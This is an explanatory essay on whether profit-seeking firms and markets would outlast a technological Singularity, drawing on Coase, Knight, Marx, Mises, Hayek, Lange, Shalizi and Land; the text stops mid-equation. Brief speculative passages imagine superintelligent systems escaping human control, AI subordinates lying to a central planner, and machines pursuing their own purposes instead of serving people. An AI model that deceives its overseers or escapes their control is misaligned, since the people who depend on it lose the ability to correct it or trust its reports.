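# Would profit-driven firms and capitalist markets survive a technological Singularity?

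## Firms, markets, capital and the Singularity defined

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machine intelligence makes technology and the economy change many times faster than before. Capitalism is an economy in which private owners hold most of the capital (machines, buildings, chips, trained AI models and other produced means of production) and firms invest it for profit in markets. Some writers expect firms and markets to survive the Singularity, and a few expect competition between firms to cause it. Others expect superintelligent machines to do away with markets. One authority might then allocate everything by instruction (central planning), a "singleton" (a single decision-making agency that no rival can check) might take charge, or machines might seize what people own.

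Part of the disagreement is about words. Someone who predicts the end of capitalism may mean that goods will be free, that all firms will merge into one, that nobody will own anything, or that the economy will stop producing for people. Those are separate predictions, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

### The Singularity and the intelligence explosion

The central idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often cited as 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be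 the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Such a machine is now usually called a superintelligence, a term that also covers a group of AIs.

Good's argument doesn't establish how fast the self-improvement loop would run. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the loop may run slowly or stall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later framed this in economic terms, asking how much additional intelligence a mind gains by reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself.

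The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge supplied the name "Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival a singularity because he thought it was a point where "our models must be discarded". His main analogy was with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and people.

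Taken strictly, that would rule out any answer to an economic question about what follows the Singularity, but Vinge did not take it so strictly. He argued that each step in automation brings such a large economic, military and even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else took the step first. In his forecast, then, rivalry drives automation up to the Singularity. He disagreed with Good about control, and thought a superintelligence would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs from people roughly as people differ from dogs. Familiar economics applies more easily to the weak kind, because a population of fast, human-like minds would still have things to trade and reasons not to trust one another.

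Economists usually express "many times faster" as a doubling time, the time an economy, a stock of machines or an ability takes to double. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by about 4.7% a year, because 2^(1/15) ≈ 1.047. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same economy would grow 4,096-fold (2^12) in a year.

In both of those cases the doubling time stays fixed, but in an intelligence explosion it would shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes 15 years, the second 7.5, the third 3.75, with each taking half as long as the last. The series adds up to 30 years, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that time. Mathematicians also call such an end point a singularity. No physical economy could follow the formula that far, so the practical question is how much growth would occur before some shortage of energy, materials or ideas slowed it.

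*AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) counts software development, translation, document review, data analysis and forecasting among the jobs that AI systems could already do in part or in full. The essay treats AI as both capital and labour, because a firm can own a trained model like a machine and copy it cheaply, but the model does work that used to need employees. By December 2026, AI had not yet made the whole economy change many times faster than before.

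### Five things that could survive separately

Capitalism combines scarcity, prices, private ownership and profit-seeking firms, and its defenders usually say it also serves people. Any of these five features could disappear while others remained.

A good is scarce if people would want more of it than exists when it is free. Scarcity and prices can exist without each other. A government can hand out scarce bread by ration card instead of selling it. Once someone has written a computer program, another copy costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from existing users, but the copyright owner can still charge for it. That price depends on a law about ownership and would last as long as somebody enforced the law.

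Private ownership can exist without prices or firms, as when a household owns its field and eats what it grows. Ownership and prices can also exist with little role for firms. The economist Ronald Coase gave the example of the Lancashire cotton industry, where a weaver could rent power and a place in a workshop and get looms and yarn on credit, obtaining separately what a factory would have brought together under one manager. Conversely, a state oil company that sells at world prices and tries to make money is a profit-seeking firm without a private owner.

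Firms and markets could survive a Singularity and the outcome could still be very bad for people. The blog essay *Ascended Economy?* on Slate Star Codex describes a company that makes batteries for cars, one of which a mother uses to take her child to soccer practice. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, its employees with robots, and its chief executive with a superintelligent algorithm that runs the business. Each replacement is a good decision for profit. Ownership, prices and the firm itself remain unchanged, but human purposes play a smaller and smaller part in what the firm does. People could also live well without firms, if something else produced what they wanted and gave it to them.

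### Why firms exist

A market is exchange between separate owners at prices that respond to supply and demand. A firm is an organisation that owns assets, directs work by authority and sells its output for gain. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, noticed that economists described the two inconsistently. They held that prices steer labour and materials to their best use, but a workman moves from one department of a factory to another because someone orders him to, not because of relative prices. This raises the question of why anyone works under orders if prices coordinate production so well.

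Coase's answer was that using prices has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. In a later article, quoted in course notes at San José State University, he added the costs of finding someone to deal with and of inspecting the work to check that the other side keeps its terms. Economists call all of these transaction costs. A firm reduces them by replacing many contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow directions, within limits, for a certain pay. This is most useful when the buyer cannot yet say what will need doing. Someone hiring help for a year may not know which tasks will matter in month seven, so the contract sets only the limits and leaves the details for later.

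Coase asked why, if organising work inside a firm saves money, one big firm does not carry on all production. He answered that as a firm grows, extra transactions cost more to organise, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where labour and materials would be most useful. Workers or suppliers may also charge a large firm more than a small one. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

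Suppose a furniture maker needs twelve jobs done each week, such as sawing, varnishing and delivery. The work itself costs the same whoever does it, but the cost of arranging it differs. Arranging a job with an outside contractor costs $10. Arranging jobs inside the firm costs $2 for the first, $4 for the second, $6 for the third, and so on. The fifth job costs $10 to arrange, the same as using a contractor, and the sixth would cost $12, so the firm does five jobs itself and buys seven. Arranging the work then costs $30 + $70 = $100 a week, compared with $120 if the firm bought everything outside and $156 if it did everything itself.

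Coase remarked that the telephone could enlarge firms by making distant operations easier to manage, or shrink them by making it easier to deal with outsiders. In the same numerical example, if an invention halves only the outside cost, to $5, the firm keeps two jobs and buys ten. If it halves only the inside costs, the firm grows to ten jobs. If it halves both, the firm stays at five. The firm's size depends on which cost falls further, and economists who have modelled AI and firm size since 2023 are largely arguing about that.

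The extreme cases matter most for the Singularity. If the inside cost stayed at $2 however many jobs the firm took on, the furniture maker would do all twelve, and a manager who could do the same across the whole economy would end up running all of it. If outside dealings cost nothing, there would be no reason for a firm. Coase noted in a footnote that private enterprise is possible without firms, since people can do jobs for one another under contract with nobody giving orders. He also saw that markets could survive alongside a single firm, because some transactions might always be cheaper to leave to prices while the firm organised everything else. Shops would remain too, unless people accepted rations instead of choosing what to buy.

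Every firm is therefore a small planned economy within a market. Coase made this comparison himself, noting that a businessman arranging his departments, like a state planner, does something that prices could have done. But he added that the state imposes its planning on industry, while firms arise voluntarily and their owners can go back to the market if they plan badly. His theory concerns the cost of making deals and does not cover a separate argument, made famous by Friedrich Hayek, that prices also combine knowledge no planner has.

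### Three meanings of profit

Suppose the furniture maker takes in $500,000 in a year and pays $420,000 for wages, wood and rent. An accountant would report a profit of $80,000. But the owner has put $600,000 of her own money into the business. That money would have earned $30,000 elsewhere at 5%, and she could have earned $35,000 managing someone else's workshop. Subtracting both amounts from the profit leaves $15,000.

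All three kinds of income have been called profit. The $80,000 is the accounting surplus. The $30,000 is the ordinary return on capital, which makes up most of what the English classical economists meant by profit. The American economist Frank Knight traced their usage to the businesses of their time, in which the man who ran the firm normally owned its capital too, so the two incomes came together. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight set out to explain the remaining $15,000. In theory it should not exist, because whenever a product sells for more than it costs to make, rivals should enter, bid up wages and the price of materials, and bring down the product's price until nothing is left over.

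Another American economist, J. B. Clark, attributed the leftover to change, such as an invention that lets its user produce for less than the going price until competitors catch up. Knight objected that change produces no leftover if everyone sees it coming. When people expect land to rise in value, for example, buyers pay for the rise in advance. If the results of inventing were equally predictable, inventors would earn wages and their backers would earn interest, as in any other trade.

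Profit in Knight's sense comes from mistaken forecasts. A business owner commits to wages and rents today and sells the product later, at a price nobody yet knows. If events differ from what the market expected, the owner gains or loses the difference between price and cost. Knight distinguished this uncertainty, which nobody can measure, from measurable risk, and argued that only the uncertainty leaves room for profit. A firm that knows how often workshops burn down can insure itself and count the premium as an ordinary cost.

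If every producer could forecast extremely well, profit in Knight's sense would shrink towards zero. The forecasts would not have to be right about each event, because accurate probabilities are enough to turn losses into ordinary costs. Capital would still earn a return, and producers who owned the capital they used would still show an accounting surplus. Owners of things whose supply cannot expand would still earn income from them, which economists call rent. Owners could therefore grow very rich without any profit in Knight's sense. They would also keep looking for gains, because competition for gains drives profit towards zero.

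The condition that *every* producer forecasts well is hard to meet. A single firm with much better forecasts than its rivals would make more profit than before. Forecasting might also get harder as forecasters improve, because each would have to predict the others and inventions would arrive faster. Knight thought that people's wants become less predictable as they move beyond necessities to matters of taste and fashion, which suggests that demand would remain somewhat uncertain in a very rich economy.

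The effect on firms is harder to work out. In Knight's imaginary economy without uncertainty, managers do routine work for a wage and there are no entrepreneurs. Coase agreed that firms would be unlikely to arise without uncertainty, but he did not think Knight's argument explained why they exist, since people can buy good judgement as advice and can promise a contractor a fixed sum without giving orders. On Coase's account, better forecasting has two opposing effects. Buyers and sellers can write long-term contracts that settle every detail in advance, which removes a reason for having employees. But the people in charge of a firm also make fewer mistakes, so it can grow larger before errors limit its size.

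## Marx, Schumpeter and the debate over planning, 1858 to 1993

### Marx on machines and profit

Knight traced profit to mistaken forecasts, but Karl Marx had earlier traced it to human labour and concluded that machines would eventually destroy profit. He made this argument in what is now called the "Fragment on Machines", a few pages of his 1857–58 notebooks that Martin Nicolaus translated into English in 1973 as part of the *Grundrisse*.

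Marx described a factory in which an automatic system of machinery does most of the work while people watch over it. Its output depends less on hours of labour than on science and technology, or what Marx called the "general intellect". (*On the origins of Marx’s general intellect* traces the phrase to the March of Intellect, a British movement of the 1820s for mass education.)

In Marx's theory, the value of a good is the labour time it takes to produce, including the labour stored in its materials and in the machines that wear out making it. A machine passes on only the labour that went into building it. Profit comes from people, because they work longer than it takes to produce what their wages buy. Suppose a machine took 1,000 hours to build and wears out after making 1,000 coats, adding one hour to the value of each. A worker adds another hour for a wage that buys goods worth 0.6 hours.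 Leaving the cloth aside, the coat is worth two hours and costs the manufacturer 1.6, for a profit of 0.4. If the machine later runs without the worker, the coat is worth one hour and costs one hour, leaving no profit.

Each manufacturer still has a reason to automate, because the first to do so can cut its costs while selling at the old price. Marx therefore saw a contradiction in capital, which keeps reducing the labour time that all profit depends on. Once direct labour stopped being the main source of wealth, he wrote, "production based on exchange value breaks down". He expected the machines to outlast capitalism, since they would be just as useful without private owners. People would spend their free time on art, science and their own development. In his forecast, prices, profit and private ownership of capital disappear, and the economy serves people better.

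Marx may not have kept to this view. Heinrich, in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, argues that it depends on a one-sided idea of crisis and on concepts that Marx later corrected in *Capital*. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, quote a passage of *Capital* that explains how low wages might stop automation early, leaving people to do work that machines could do. A manufacturer compares the cost of a machine with the wages it saves, and those wages are worth less than the labour it replaces. If a machine takes 80 hours of labour to make and replaces 100 hours of work that the manufacturer buys for wages worth 60 hours, using it would save society 20 hours, but the manufacturer would lose the equivalent of 20.

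The standard reply to Marx is that machines can earn a return without any labour, as long as they are useful, scarce and privately owned. Suppose a company's 100 robots replace any that wear out and build ten more in a year, without human help. If people want more robots than exist, the company can sell the extra ten or hire them out. Marx knew an early version of this argument from the Earl of Lauderdale, who treated machinery as a source of value independent of labour. Marx called it absurd and cited Thomas Hodgskin's answer that a road-builder may share profits with the road's users but the road itself cannot. That is true, but the road's owner can charge a toll whether or not anyone still works on it.

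Labour also has no special place in the mathematics. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who worked out how to calculate an optimal plan, argued that values in such a plan are proportional to the labour each good requires. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, pointed out that the same proof would work for any other input, so one could equally have a water or electricity theory of value. Cottrell and Cockshott, who favour planning by labour time, concede that the choice of labour may look arbitrary to a modern mathematician, but they endorse Farjoun and Machover's defence of it.

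Some Marxists still hold this premise. In *Intelecto geral*, Marques (2022) describes the worker as the only agent able to create value, and automation as a process that drives workers out of production. If that is a definition of value, the robot company could still have income, but a Marxist would have to call it something else. A Marxist could also count some AIs as workers, though a model that a company owns outright would still be a machine. An AI that sold its labour for a wage and had to buy its own electricity would be in much the same position as Marx's wage-worker, and an employer could profit from it in the same way.

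The robot company's income would be an ordinary return on capital, not profit in Knight's sense. That return could fall close to zero if robots multiplied until people had little use for more of them. The owners of whatever the robots still needed, such as land, would then collect rent.

### Schumpeter on routine innovation

The economist Joseph Schumpeter also expected capitalism to end, but through its success. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he described the entrepreneur as someone who pushes new products and methods through against the resistance of people used to the old ones. He thought this job was disappearing, because large companies had research departments where trained specialists produced improvements more or less to order, and the public had come to expect constant change. Salaried managers could run such a company, and its owners, who now held shares instead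 of a factory they knew, would care less about defending it. An economy of large bureaucratic firms would then be fairly easy to turn into a socialist one.

In the extreme case of automated research, an AI system would choose the problems, run the experiments, design the product and estimate the demand, leaving nothing for a human entrepreneur to do. If every firm had an equally good system, new products would earn only ordinary returns, as Knight said of predictable inventions. A firm whose system was much better than its rivals' could still make very large profits while its lead lasted.

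Neither outcome would change who owns the firm. Shareholders could still own a company in which no person had any new ideas, so Schumpeter's conclusion also depends on his claim that such owners would lose the will or the political support to keep it. His forecast has not come true so far. Corporate and state laboratories have grown enormously since 1942, but founders of new firms still built the personal-computer and web-search businesses.

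A socialist economy would need some other way to pay for new ideas. Cottrell and Cockshott propose an "innovation budget", a fixed share of society's labour time that people with new ideas could apply for. They would divide it between two or more agencies, so that someone rejected by one could try another. This would keep a little of the rivalry that exists between private investors.

### Mises on the missing prices

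Schumpeter thought that a socialist economy could work out its costs. Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, had denied this. Mises allowed that a socialist state could have money and even a market in consumer goods. If people who received coupons for tobacco traded one cigar for five cigarettes, the authorities could see how much people wanted each. But he argued that capital goods would have no prices, because the state would own all of them and nobody would buy or sell them.

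Mises's main example was a new railway. It would make some goods cheaper to transport, but building and running it would use labour, iron, coal and machines. In a market economy, the railway's planners can add up these costs in money and compare them with the saving on transport. Without prices, Mises thought, the state could only guess. He made an exception for an economy in which nothing changed, because it could keep using the methods it had inherited from the market.

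Mises rejected labour time as a substitute for money. Suppose product P takes eight hours of labour and two units of a raw material, while product Q takes nine hours and one unit. If each unit of the material takes an hour to extract, both products require ten hours in total. But P uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is running out. Cottrell and Cockshott reply that planners could fund research into substitutes by charging the industries that use such a material. They add that markets have the same weakness. Their example is American farmers who moved onto cheap, fertile land in the West and exhausted it, with results that became clear in the Dust Bowl of the 1930s.

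### What a price does, and how a planner could copy it

Suppose there are six bars of tin, and a cannery and a solder maker both want them. The cannery's first bar would add $100 to the value of what it makes, and the next five would add $90, $80, $70, $60 and $50. The solder maker's first four bars would add $95, $65, $35 and $5.

Giving four bars of tin to the cannery and two to the solder maker adds the most, $500 in all. An equal split would add only $465. If tin sells for $62 a bar, the two producers will choose the better split without discussing it. The cannery will buy the four bars that are worth more than $62 to it, the solder maker will buy two, and no tin will be left over.

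A planner who knew both lists could reach the same result by picking the six most valuable uses. A seventh bar would add $60 and losing the sixth would cost $65, so a bar of tin is worth between $60 and $65 to this small economy. Economists call this a shadow price, the amount by which the best attainable result would change with a little more or less of an input. It falls in the same range as the market price, but it exists without any buying, selling or private ownership. If there were more tin than anyone could use, both prices would be zero.

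The general problem, as Shalizi (2012) describes it in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, has the same form. The planner chooses a list of outputs *y* to maximize *v·y* while keeping *Cy* ≤ *x*, where *v* is the value of each product, *x* is the inputs available, and *C* is how much of each input each product needs. The solution includes a shadow price for every input.

Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown by 1908 that a socialist economy would in principle have to solve much the same equations as a competitive market. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins answered that nobody could solve so many equations in practice. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to avoid solving them on paper. A Central Planning Board would announce a price for each capital good. Managers of state enterprises would have to take these prices as given, use the cheapest combination of inputs,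 and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus.

For the six bars of tin, the board's search might go like this:

| Board's price per bar | Cannery asks for | Solder maker asks for | Total | Board's next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | 5 | 2 | 7 | raise the price |
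| $75 | 3 | 1 | 4 | lower the price |
| $62 | 4 | 2 | 6 | keep the price |

In Lange's scheme, the board finds the right price without seeing either producer's list. The scheme would keep prices but abolish private ownership of capital, and Lange hoped it would make incomes more equal. Mises had already objected to this kind of arrangement, arguing that if a state coal syndicate sold coal to a state iron syndicate, the payment would not be a real price unless each syndicate owned its mines and works.

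Cottrell and Cockshott raise a more practical difficulty. At $55 the producers ask for seven bars but there are only six, so one producer goes short, and the shortage spreads to its customers while the board is still adjusting the price. In a market, the tin would go to whoever paid most for it. Jacek Kochanowicz, who wrote an introduction for the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, summarises another objection Hayek made in 1940. The board would need many inspectors to check the managers' sums, and it was unclear what would stop the managers from cheating.

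### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the equations leave out the main problem, which is that nobody has the figures to put into them. Much useful knowledge is about particular times and places. One person knows of a ship that will sail half empty, another of a machine standing idle. Statistics combine such cases and lose the details that matter. The knowledge also goes out of date, so a central office that collected it might act too late.

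Hayek's own example was tin. If a mine closes, the price rises, and users all over the world economise on tin without knowing why it has become scarce. Suppose the supply in the example above falls from six bars to four. The price rises to about $75, and the cannery and the solder maker each buy one bar less. Those two bars had the least valuable uses, at $70 and $65, but neither producer has to know anything about the other or about the mine.

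Schumpeter had argued that consumers, by valuing finished goods, also value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that this holds only for a single mind that also knows how much there is of every input. A planner could not have found the $62 from the producers' lists alone, because it also depended on there being six bars.

But Hayek thought that even a mind with all the information would need something like prices. Reconsidering the whole plan after every small change would be wasteful, so even a sole planner would attach a number to each scarce resource and consult those numbers. A superintelligence that ran an entire economy might therefore use shadow prices constantly, even though nothing was for sale.

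In Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, the economist Lynne Kiesling extends the argument about knowledge by saying that some of the relevant knowledge does not exist until somebody has to choose. People may not know what they would pay for a can of sparkling water until they see one for $1.99 at an airport or reach a café after walking five miles on a hot day. Other knowledge is tacit, like how to ride a bicycle, and people use it without being able to explain it. She concludes that no amount of computing power or AI can replace markets.

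Her examples show that asking people in advance would be a poor way to plan, but not that prediction would fail. A planner might learn from millions of earlier purchases how much people will pay for a cold drink after a long walk, even if none of them could say in advance.

### How much computing a plan would take

Near the end of his life, Lange returned to the argument in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He wrote that he would now answer Hayek and Robbins by putting the equations on a computer, which would solve them "in less than a second". He described the market as a pre-electronic computing device that was slow, liable to swing back and forth without settling, and made some people richer and others poorer every time it adjusted. But he accepted that some economic problems were too large for any computer, and expected socialist managers to use both methods. He thought computers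 would be most useful for long-term investment, because today's prices reflect conditions that the investment itself will change.

The estimate of one second was far too optimistic. In his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev, a former economist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, repeats the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko's joke that computers would need 30,000 years to draw up a complete and balanced plan for one year.

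Cottrell and Cockshott got the figure down to 17 minutes. They wanted to find the total labour that goes into every product, including the labour in its inputs. The labour value of product *i* is

*vᵢ* = *λᵢ* + *aᵢ₁v₁* + *aᵢ₂v₂* + … + *aᵢₙvₙ*,

where *λᵢ* is the labour used directly and *aᵢⱼ* is the amount of product *j* that goes into one unit of *i*. The same calculation shows how much steel, coal and so on the economy must produce to deliver a chosen list of final goods. For an economy with 10 million products, the standard textbook method would have taken a fast computer of the mid-1980s about 1.5 million years. A method that starts with a guess and improves it 20 times would have taken about three years. Finally, they noticed that most products need only a small fraction of the others as direct inputs. If the average is 100, the computer can skip all the zeros and finish in about 1,000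 seconds.

In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi accepts that this works but says it solves an easier problem. It adds up what a plan requires after somebody has decided what to produce and how. In the tin example, it calculates that four batches of cans and two of solder need six bars, but the hard part is deciding to make four of one and two of the other. Cottrell and Cockshott do propose to adjust the list of consumer goods to what people buy, and to economise on labour. But labour is only one of many scarce inputs, and each change of plan means adding everything up again.

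Shalizi's own estimate is for the harder problem of finding the best plan. For *n* quantities to decide, *m* constraints and a permitted error of *ε*, the number of steps was at most proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

with the best method known in 2012. When the constraints multiply along with the quantities, the time grows roughly as *n*^3.5, so a problem 1,000 times as large takes about 30 billion times as long. Settling for a rougher answer hardly helps, because *ε* appears only inside a logarithm.

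Software of the time could handle about 12 million quantities on a desktop computer in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it took one second. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, but planners must also decide where each product goes, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only 1,000 locations there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes about 1,000 years even on that assumption. Calculating only prices, as Lange's followers might prefer, is just as hard by any known method.

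The figure depends heavily on the exponent, and theorists have improved on the method Shalizi used. If the time grew as *n*^2.5, the same plan would take one year. If it grew in proportion to *n*, which Shalizi regards as the best anyone could hope for, it would take 17 minutes. He also estimated that about 35 doublings of computing speed, or half a century at the historical rate, would cancel out the factor of 30 billion.

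The formula also assumes that producing on a large scale brings no savings. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a great deal of fuel even if it carries one passenger, and a planner cannot schedule a tenth of a flight. Problems with many such fixed costs are generally much harder to solve, and no known method solves all of them efficiently. These costs are very common in an economy of software and AI models, where the first copy is expensive and the rest cost almost nothing.

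Shalizi adds that the proofs that markets find the best allocation also fail when there are fixed costs. This weakens the computational case against planning. A planner would only have to find a better plan than markets do, not the best one possible, and nobody has shown how much computing that would take.

He also describes an obvious shortcut, in which a planner could divide the economy into parts and give each to a separate processor that works mostly independently. Each processor would then be something like a firm, and exchanging some prices and quantities would prevent the worst mismatches between them. A superintelligent planner might find this arrangement useful too. It would look like a market from the outside, although one owner could hold all the parts.

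### Which obstacles greater intelligence would remove

The debate raised three different obstacles to planning. The planner has to do an enormous calculation, gather knowledge scattered among many people, and get those people to tell the truth and carry out the plan. Maltsev was confident that socialist planners would fail even with 30,000 years of computer time, because he relied on Mises's argument about ownership and not on the size of the calculation.

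Greater intelligence would help planners most with calculation, through better methods and faster machines, but these gains might not outpace the growth of the economy. When calculation time grows as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of products, doubling the number of products requires about 11 times as much calculation. If a Singularity multiplied the number of products as quickly as it multiplied computing power, planning everything centrally would become harder.

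AI would remove part of the knowledge problem. A planner with sensors in every warehouse could know about a half-empty ship. If AI systems did most of the work, the planner could also copy their skills as software, which is impossible with a human shipper's experience. Daron Acemoglu, and Erik Brynjolfsson with Zoë Hitzig, have asked whether AI undermines Hayek's case in this way. But Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and in a Singularity they would change very quickly. Information would still take time to reach the centre, and conditions would have changed again by the time an answer came back.

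Incentives are different, because lying results from conflicting interests, not stupidity. Suppose a planner hands out the six bars of tin for free, based on what producers say each bar is worth to them. The solder maker could claim that its first three bars were worth $95, $92 and $90. It would receive three bars, and the total value would fall from $500 to $465. In a market, it would have to pay at least $70 to outbid the cannery for the third bar, which is worth only $35 to it.

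Mises thought that managers without a stake in the business would never run it well. Cottrell and Cockshott disagree, and note that Mises and Hayek did not need the prospect of great wealth to do their best work in defence of capitalism. The Soviet record gives some support to each side. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, Soviet managers had strong incentives, including bonuses, transfers to Moscow and, in Stalin's time, the threat of death. They still gamed their targets, for example by making ten million defective products instead of slightly fewer good ones. But the review describes the allocation of supplies as a bigger problem than motivation.

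A more intelligent planner would be better at detecting lies, but if its subordinates were AIs with their own aims, they would also lie more skillfully. The conflict would disappear only if everyone wanted the same thing. A planner that worked entirely through copies of itself might come close to that, provided the copies kept its goals, but people would still have reasons to exaggerate their needs.

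Even with honest reports, somebody has to decide what the plan is for. Shalizi's *v* gives the value of every product relative to the others, such as a towel compared with a nappy. A firm can take these values from the prices its customers pay. The planner of a whole economy cannot aim at profit, because the economy would only be earning money from itself. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in millions of details, each of which favours some people over others. Markets also favour some people, because they give more weight to the wishes of those with more money.

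A superintelligence could calculate the consequences of any set of values, but this would not settle whose wishes should count for more. Central planning would be easiest for a machine that planned for its own purposes and had no interest in serving people, because it would already know what it wanted and would not have to reconcile anyone's wishes or find out what people would pay for a cold drink.

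## Growth by expansion, as Land and Hanson described it, 1993 to 2017

Nick Land and Robin Hanson started from growth, whereas the debate over planning was about how an economy should allocate what it has. Capitalist economies put much of their output back into producing more, and neither writer thought that smarter machines would stop this. Land, a British philosopher, treated capitalism and AI as one process. Hanson, an American economist, used standard growth theory to work out what would happen to wages, interest and firms if machines could do nearly all human work. Cosma Shalizi and the novelist Charles Stross argued that industrial capitalism had already brought about something like the Singularity.

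### Land on capitalism as AI

Land's essay "Machinic Desire", a mixture of French philosophy, cybernetics and science fiction, describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". The essay was reprinted in his collection *Fanged Noumena* (2011). D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* dates it to 1993 and says Land means that the future acts on the past. A more ordinary reading is that when each stage of a process builds on the results of the one before, the early stages can look as if they were aiming at the last, even though nobody planned it.

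Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) explains the process by contrasting two kinds of feedback. A thermostat corrects every departure from a set temperature. In commerce and industry, by contrast, sales pay for factories, factories give merchants more to sell, and each round is larger than the last. Land called mankind this loop's "temporary host, not its master" and thought the loop had no purpose except its own growth.

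Land never set the argument out in order, but it comes down to four steps:

1. Firms that earn a higher return and reinvest it end up with most of the capital, whatever their owners are like.
2. Intelligence raises the return, because it improves designs, forecasts and decisions. Investors therefore pay for whatever supplies it most cheaply, which used to mean educating people and now increasingly means building computers.
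3. Better computers raise returns again, including the return on designing computers, so the loop speeds up.
4. Once machines supply intelligence more cheaply than people do, the loop can continue without people.

The first step is compound interest. Suppose two firms start with $1 million each and reinvest everything they earn, one at 5% a year and the other at 10%. After 50 years they have about $11 million and $117 million, and the second firm owns 91% of the total. Land applied the same reasoning to a capitalist who tries to double $10 billion. He thought greed was the wrong explanation, because someone with different tastes would have ended up with less capital.

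For the last step, Land borrowed an analogy from the roboticist Hans Moravec and compared people to clay. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first genetic material grew on clay crystals, which copied themselves crudely. Its carbon molecules depended on the crystals at first, then took over more of the copying, and eventually did without them.

In a short conference talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) said that whether the two are the same thing had been his only real question for twenty years. His evidence was a resemblance between AI research and free-market economics. Researchers who built robots from simple parts, or wired up circuits at random, found that order could appear without a designer, and supporters of free markets said the same about economies. He also compared people who want safeguards on AI to people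 who want to regulate markets. But many things organise themselves without being capitalist, including ant colonies and snowflakes, so the resemblance cannot show that AI and capitalism are one process.

### What selection for growth implies

The four steps require that whatever produces gains keeps them and uses them to expand. Private ownership is one way to arrange this. Bacteria do it without property, and the strain that divides fastest soon fills the dish. A state could also reinvest the surplus of its enterprises, and a machine that built copies of itself could expand without trading with anyone. If one of these grew faster than an economy of private firms, selection for growth would favour it. The argument therefore predicts growth, but not capitalism unless private ownership and exchange produce the fastest growth at every level of technology.

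Land avoided this problem through his definition of capital. His 2017 essay describes capital as "nothing beside the abstract accelerative social factor", and adds that anything able to keep feeding the acceleration must be capital. He used this definition to dismiss Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who in 2013 proposed to speed up technology while getting rid of capitalism. By his definition they could not succeed, because a socialist economy or a superintelligent central planner that accelerated technology would also count as capital. Oscar Tyler, of Newcastle University, similarly reads Land's capitalism as a self-intensifying process more than a market arrangement.

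"Machinic Desire" is less clear about which features of capitalism would last. Land calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the productive system and compares abolishing them to removing a brain's cortex. This resembles Hayek's argument that prices coordinate an economy in ways no planner can. But Land also says that human ownership has become almost meaningless as finance is automated, and near the end of the essay the market "melts to automatism". He forecasts that growth will continue while private ownership becomes a formality and the economy stops serving people. Prices would last for a while but may eventually disappear. Moravec's analogy also allows for this, since markets might be part of the clay that is replaced.

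The steps also have gaps. Owners can spend their gains, governments can tax them, and few firms keep an advantage for 50 years. Intelligence isn't always the cheapest way to expand, because a firm may do better by buying its competitors or lobbying for a monopoly.

e-flux's *Escape Velocities* objects that real capitalism has produced slightly better consumer gadgets, political inertia and ecological collapse in place of the acceleration Land expected. Competing firms have since built large AI models, so the complaint about gadgets now has less force. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, grants that automation keeps Land's idea from being pure fantasy, but criticises him for ignoring the climate crisis. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, the French philosophers from whom Land took much of his vocabulary, later warned that this kind of runaway change could do harm, and Tuomas notes that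 Land brushed the warning aside. The objection applies to the mechanism as well as to the mood of Land's writing. A runaway process can destroy what it runs on, as a fire does.

### Hanson on why most inventions do not speed up growth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what a technology would have to do to make an economy grow much faster. He treated growth as a matter of supply and demand for investment. Technology determines which projects are possible and how much each would return. Human nature determines how much people will save. They are impatient, and they have less reason to save if they expect to be richer later.

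His model has three main equations. In the simplest case they are

*r* = *p* + *g*,  *r* = *iA*,  *g* + *n* = *sA*.

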